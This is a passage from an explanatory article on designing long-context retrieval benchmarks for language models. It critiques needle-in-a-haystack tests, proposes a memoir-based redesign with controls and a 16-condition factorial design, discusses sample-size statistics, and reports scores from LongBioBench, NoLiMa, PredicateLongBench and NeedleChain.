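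The labels are meaningless, so outside knowledge can't help with either task. The 18-point difference suggests that a chain of lookups is still harder for a strong 2026 model than a single search at the same length. Mythos 5's score on breadth-first search fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 on longer inputs, partly because the task itself becomes harder. As Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network.

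### What the test is still good for

The needle test is cheap, and testers can control the length of the text and the needle's position exactly. By contrast, Karpinska and colleagues spent $3,330 on writing and checking the NoCha claims and about $8,000 on running the commercial models. They keep most of the claims private so that developers can't train on them, and they need new books as the old ones enter models' training data. It is also hard to work out why a model fails on a novel.

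Needle tests can also be useful for small experimental models. *SATFormer* (2026) compares designs trained on texts of 4,000 tokens and then extended to 32,000. An ordinary transformer's needle score fell from 68.0% to 7.3%, while the score of a design called MUDDFormer fell only from 88.7% to 65.3%. The paper describes this as a "targeted stress test" of retrieval beyond the training length and explicitly does not present it as evidence of general long-context ability. This use of the test is reasonable because a difference that large would matter for almost any task.

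Other measures that take little compute also predict poorly. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compares models with small design differences and tests how well measurements taken before developers extend the context window predict HELMET scores afterwards. Training loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, explained 29% of the variation. Even HELMET scores from before the extension explained only 32%.

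Failing the needle test can warn of poor performance on other long-context tasks. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2 57B scored 36.0% on needles and close to zero on re-ranking and cited answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro had nearly the same needle score, but that score was a false alarm, so a tester should read some of the failed answers before attributing them to the model's memory.

A model's needle score can also stay high after its performance on other tasks has dropped. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2 57B still found every needle, but its re-ranking score had fallen from 53.3 to 22.3. At 64,000 tokens, it found 87% of the needles and scored 6.5 on re-ranking.

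## Building a test without these cues

A needle test would give earlier warning of such failures if it removed the cues that real documents lack. But removing one cue can easily introduce another, so testers also need controls that show which cues remain.

### Three criteria and a scorecard

Yang and colleagues designed LongBioBench around three criteria:

- **Seamless context:** the needle is fluent prose and belongs with the text around it.
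- **Controllable setting:** a tester can change one feature at a time and add new tasks.
- **Sound evaluation:** the model can't answer from what it learned in training, and the scoring doesn't rely on another model's judgement.

They split each criterion in two, added a column for low cost, and rated ten benchmarks. The table gives five of them.

| Benchmark | Cheap | Fluent | Coherent | Configurable | Extendable | Prevents leaks | Reliable metric |
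|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCha | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| HELMET (realistic tasks) | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| RULER | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NoLiMa | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LongBioBench | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

LongBioBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks with full marks, but its designers chose the criteria. Several ratings are debatable. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* lists HELMET among the benchmarks that testers can set to any length. NoLiMa gets a "no" for extendable, although other researchers have since added second needles to it. It gets a "yes" for preventing leaks, although by Chroma's count most of its questions need outside facts. NoCha gets a "no" for preventing leaks, although nearly all its books were new and most of its claims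 are private.

The most doubtful rating is the "yes" that LongBioBench gives itself for coherence, because its biographies have no logical order and repeat each person's full name far more often than ordinary prose would. The criteria also don't cover literal matches between question and needle, so the ratings don't reflect that NoLiMa removes these matches or that LongBioBench has questions containing the name in the needle.

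### The Dolores Park test, rewritten

A tester could keep Kamradt's question about the best thing to do in San Francisco but remove the cues by replacing Graham's essays with a memoir of a year in the city. The memoir would suit the question better because the essays are not about days out in San Francisco. A 75,000-word memoir would be about 100,000 tokens long, and if it came out after the models finished training, it is unlikely to be in their training data.

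The needle should match the memoirist's style. It must not mention the sandwich, because a model might have memorized that detail in training. The tester could instead draw a food and a place at random for each test item and write, for example, "Of all my afternoons in the city, none beat the one with cold noodles on the steps at Fort Mason."

Kamradt's question shares nine of its ten words with its needle. The question "Which outing did the author enjoy most?" shares only one of its seven words, "the", with the new needle. Answering it also requires no specialist knowledge, unlike answering a question about the Semper Opera House.

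The tester then has to make sure nothing else in the memoir answers the question. A keyword search could miss an answer worded differently, so a person or a second model should go through the book in short chunks and list every passage that praises an outing. The tester can cut any that answer the question or choose another book. NoLiMa filtered its haystacks for similar reasons.

Next come the distractors, each of which fails the question in one respect, like the four that Chroma wrote:

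- "My sister swore by dumplings on the benches in Washington Square."
- "The low point was soup on the ferry dock in the rain."
- "Until that spring I would have picked tacos on the wall at Ocean Beach."
- "I had high hopes for oysters on the pier, but we never went."

A few are enough to start with, since Gao and colleagues found that the first hard distractors do far more harm than later ones.

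Finally, the tester leaves the memoir in its original order and inserts the needle only where it makes sense, such as after an account of another afternoon. The depths are then no longer evenly spaced, as they are in the usual heat map, but testing ten suitable places spread through the book would still show whether position matters.

Some tests already match needles to their surroundings. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) plants French medical sentences in clinical documents, such as one saying that a patient received 200 mg of morphine intravenously. The model has to say whether a given fact is present. In half the items, the fact is absent but follows the same template with other details, so noticing a sentence about a drug isn't enough.

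### Controls

Five controls show what else could explain a score on the new test.

| Control | What the model gets | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| No context | The question only | Whether the model knows or can guess the answer |
| Needle alone | The question, the needle and the distractors | Whether the question is hard even in a short text |
| Needle removed | The memoir and distractors without the needle | Whether another passage seems to answer the question, or the model invents an answer |
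| Question withheld | The full text and a request to find the inserted sentence | Whether the needle stands out |
| Same needle in filler | The needle among Graham's essays | How much of the difficulty comes from the memoir |

If the model does well with the needle alone, a confusing question can't explain its failures in the full text.

The needle-removed control works best when paired with a version of the same test that includes the needle. Yang and colleagues noticed that weaker models refuse to answer more often as a task gets harder. To keep a model from earning any credit by always refusing, they gave credit only if it answered correctly when the fact was present and said the fact was missing when they had removed it.

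They tested Qwen2.5 7B at stages of the training that extended its context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Its retrieval accuracy peaked after about 4,000 of the 20,000 training steps. Meanwhile, it became steadily worse at citing its sources and at admitting that an answer was missing. A plain retrieval test would have shown the improvement in retrieval but not these declines.

### Sixteen conditions

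The controls can show that a model is using a cue, but they don't measure how much the cue contributes or how it combines with others. To measure both, the tester can vary four factors, with two settings each, and run all 16 combinations.

| Factor | Setting likely to be easier | Setting likely to be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Literal match | "Of all the author's afternoons in the city, which was the best?" | "Which outing did the author enjoy most?" |
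| Fit | "Log entry 212: my afternoons in the city, ranked first, cold noodles on the steps at Fort Mason." | "Of all my afternoons in the city, none beat the one with cold noodles on the steps at Fort Mason." |
| Distractors | None | Four |
| Sentence order | Shuffled | Original |

The test varies the literal match by changing only the question, and the fit by changing only the wording of the planted sentences. Both needles contain "afternoons" and "city", so the first question matches either one. The log entry imitates the RULER needle, which Tandon and colleagues describe as "distinguished by its clear irrelevance to the rest of the passage". When the needle is a log entry, the distractors should be log entries too, because otherwise the needle's form would single it out.

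Existing tests fall into only a few of the 16 cells. This classification is rough. For example, NoLiMa's haystacks keep sentences in order within each short passage.

| | No distractors, original order | No distractors, out of order | Distractors, original order | Distractors, out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared words, out of place** | Dolores Park | Passkey | | |
| **Shared words, fits** | | | | LongBioBench |
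| **Few shared words, out of place** | | NoLiMa | | |
| **Few shared words, fits** | | | The rewritten test | |

Dolores Park and NoLiMa differ in both literal match and order, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. Chroma studied versions of all four factors, but mostly in separate experiments, which can't show how the factors combine.

In the full design, the average effect of a factor is the mean score of the eight conditions with one setting minus the mean of the eight with the other. The tester can also see whether the effect of one cue depends on another. Suppose the log entry raises accuracy from 90% to 95% when the question shares the needle's words, but from 60% to 75% when it doesn't. Oddness then adds 5 points in the first case and 15 in the second. Statisticians call this 10-point difference an interaction. The comparison would show how much oddness helps a model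 that can also match words, which NoLiMa leaves open.

The text should be long enough for the model to make some mistakes in every condition. If the model scores 100% in most of them, the design can't show any effect.

### How many items the design needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test items that a comparison needs. In simplified form it is

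n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the difference the tester wants to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between two scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose accuracy is near 80% and the tester wants to detect a difference of 5 points. A right-or-wrong score has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the two conditions use separate items, the variances add to 0.32, and the tester needs about 1,000 items per condition (7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0025). With LongBioBench's 800 items per test, the tester could reliably detect a difference of about 5.6 points this way.

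Reusing the same memoirs and facts in every condition usually reduces the number of items needed, because an item that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others. V is then the share of items the model gets right in only one of the two conditions, minus d². *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that V was usually close to the variance of a single score. If the same holds here, V is 0.16 and about 500 items are enough. If the model's result changes between conditions on only 10% of items, about 300 are enough. Reuse does not reduce the number of items needed if results in the two conditions are uncorrelated.

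With 500 items, the design takes 8,000 prompts and 800 million input tokens per model. A tester measuring only the average effect of each factor could use about 125 separate items per condition, because each side of the comparison combines eight conditions. Detecting a 5-point interaction between two factors takes four times as many items.

Averaging several answers to each question also makes it possible to detect smaller differences between models. Wang calculates that, on a set of 164 programming questions, the smallest detectable difference between two models is 11 points if they answer separate questions once each. It falls to between 2 and 4 points if they answer the same questions and several answers to each are averaged.

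The formula assumes that items are independent, but ten prompts made by moving one needle to ten places are not. NoLiMa's 7,540 tests per length come from only 58 question-needle pairs. Miller found that on one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases to estimate uncertainty.

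Comparing every pair of sixteen conditions takes 120 tests. If none of the factors mattered, about six would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Making the model cite the needle

A model could still guess the right answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, from October 2026, numbers every line of the text and asks the model for an answer and the lines that support it. Its strictest score gives credit only if the answer is right and the model has cited all the evidence.

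Each question in one test required two to four facts from different news articles. The model received those articles and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total.

| Model | Questions | Right answer | Right answer and all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 86.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 82.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88.5% | 30.0% |
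| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 54.0% | 2.0% |

The gaps are large, but they don't mean that the models guessed most of their answers. A model that cites each of three facts 60% of the time would cite all three only 22% of the time. It might also cite a different line that supports the answer just as well.

Asking for citations can also change the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 68% right without them and 82% with them, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 54%. A tester should therefore run the test both with and without the request for citations.

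The same researchers built a haystack from a pool of 66,834 invented one-sentence facts and planted two linked facts in it, for example that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable and that the company is based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length up to 1 million characters, or more than 200,000 tokens. The researchers attribute the high scores to distractors that had few words in common with the needles. A haystack made entirely of plausible facts can therefore still leave the needles easy to find.

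They also updated part of NoLiMa. At 1 million characters, when they asked only for an answer, GPT-5 got all 16 one-hop questions and 15 of the 16 two-hop questions right, and Gemini 3 Flash got 16 and 13. Each question is worth about 6 percentage points, and the needles came from only two common-sense groups. Even so, these models coped with missing word matches at lengths where the 2024 models failed.

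In the version whose second needle contradicts world knowledge, the first needle is that a character is vegan and the second is that falafel contains minced lamb. The question is which character can't eat falafel. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% with a true second needle to 69.2% with a false one. False needles are a useful extra control, although a model that hesitates to accept that falafel contains lamb isn't reading badly.

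### Changing one kind of difficulty at a time

PredicateLongBench, from July 2026, gains further control by replacing ordinary prose with a list of random letter strings about 128,000 tokens long. The model has to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. The benchmark removes any second answer that arises by chance, and it varies the difficulty in separate ways, such as asking for the longest sorted run or adding eight near-misses with one pair swapped.

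They also used the words of real documents up to 365,000 tokens long, discarding any that would make the task trivial. The table shows accuracy for three models at high reasoning effort.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, find a sorted run | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Random strings, find the longest run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Random strings, near-misses scattered | 1% | 0% | 2% |
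| Random strings, near-misses beside the target | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Real documents, find a sorted run | 61% | 36% | 6% |
| Real documents, near-misses scattered | 49% | 36% | 11% |

Adding eight near-misses lowered Opus 4.6's score from 97% to 1% in random strings, but only from 61% to 49% in real documents. GPT-5.4's score in real documents didn't change. The large drop therefore depends heavily on the artificial text.

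Many failures also came from a limit of 16,000 output tokens, which left the models too little room to write out their search. With 128,000 output tokens, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. It then fell to 10% when the designers used shorter strings, which raised the number of strings from about 26,000 to 60,000 without adding tokens to the context. Contexts with the same token count can therefore require very different amounts of searching.

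These tasks contain no needle that stands out from the surrounding text, and they are a good way to study search, but because their text has no meaning, they are a poor guide to how a model reads something like a memoir.

### A context with nothing to skip

*NeedleChain* (Moon and Lim, 2025) has no haystack. One sentence gives a person's weekly pay, and each of the others compares two people's pay, as in "B earns twice as much as A." The question is about the last person in the chain, so the model needs every sentence to answer it. The sentences appear in the order the model needs them in a forward chain, in reverse order in a backward chain, and in random order in a mixed chain.

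For comparison, their NeedleStack test includes sentences that state each person's pay outright. The question is about one person, so all the other sentences are the haystack. The table shows Qwen3 32B's accuracy.

| Sentences | Approximate tokens | NeedleStack | Forward | Mixed | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 200 | 99.5% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
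| 50 | 500 | 99.5% | 80.5% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 99.5% | 47.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Moon and Lim conclude that models can't fully take in even short contexts. The forward scores are weak evidence for this, because a chain of 200 sentences has 199 links and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that handles each link correctly 99.6% of the time would get about 45% of these chains right. Most errors in the 50-sentence chains were mistakes in calculation, but in longer chains models increasingly left people out.

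The differences between the orders are better evidence, because every order uses the same sentences and sums. They also qualify the finding that shuffled text is easier. Shuffling may help when the model needs only one sentence, but it hurts when the model has to connect several.

NeedleChain has no filler and no out-of-place needle, but a model can still use literal matches to follow names from one sentence to the next. All its tasks involve arithmetic, and Moon and Lim could test only a few reasoning models because of the computing required.

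### New cues and other costs

Generated text tends to be uniform in ways its designers didn't intend. LongBioBench's standard biographies are so regular that a short program could answer every question by searching for a name and a phrase. Needles written by a language model can carry a subtler cue, because their style may stand out in a memoir written by a person. The control that withholds the question would help reveal this cue.

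Natural documents avoid that uniformity, but a model may have memorised them. Bayram notes that when a random passphrase is hidden in a public-domain book, the model can't have learned the passphrase in training but may have seen the surrounding text. Yang and colleagues worry that a model could then identify the needle as the sentence that wasn't in the original. Using recent books reduces this risk, but only until newer models are trained on them.

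Generating new items for each run stops a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train on the format. The program that generates the test can also produce 500,000 training items, and a model could learn from them to look for the author's favourite outing without getting better at reading memoirs. Keeping the items private doesn't help much if the format is public. To check for this, a tester can write a second, private set with different subjects, question forms and kinds of distractor, and use models trained on neither format to match its difficulty to that of the first. If a new model then does much better on the public set than on the private one, it has probably learned the public format.
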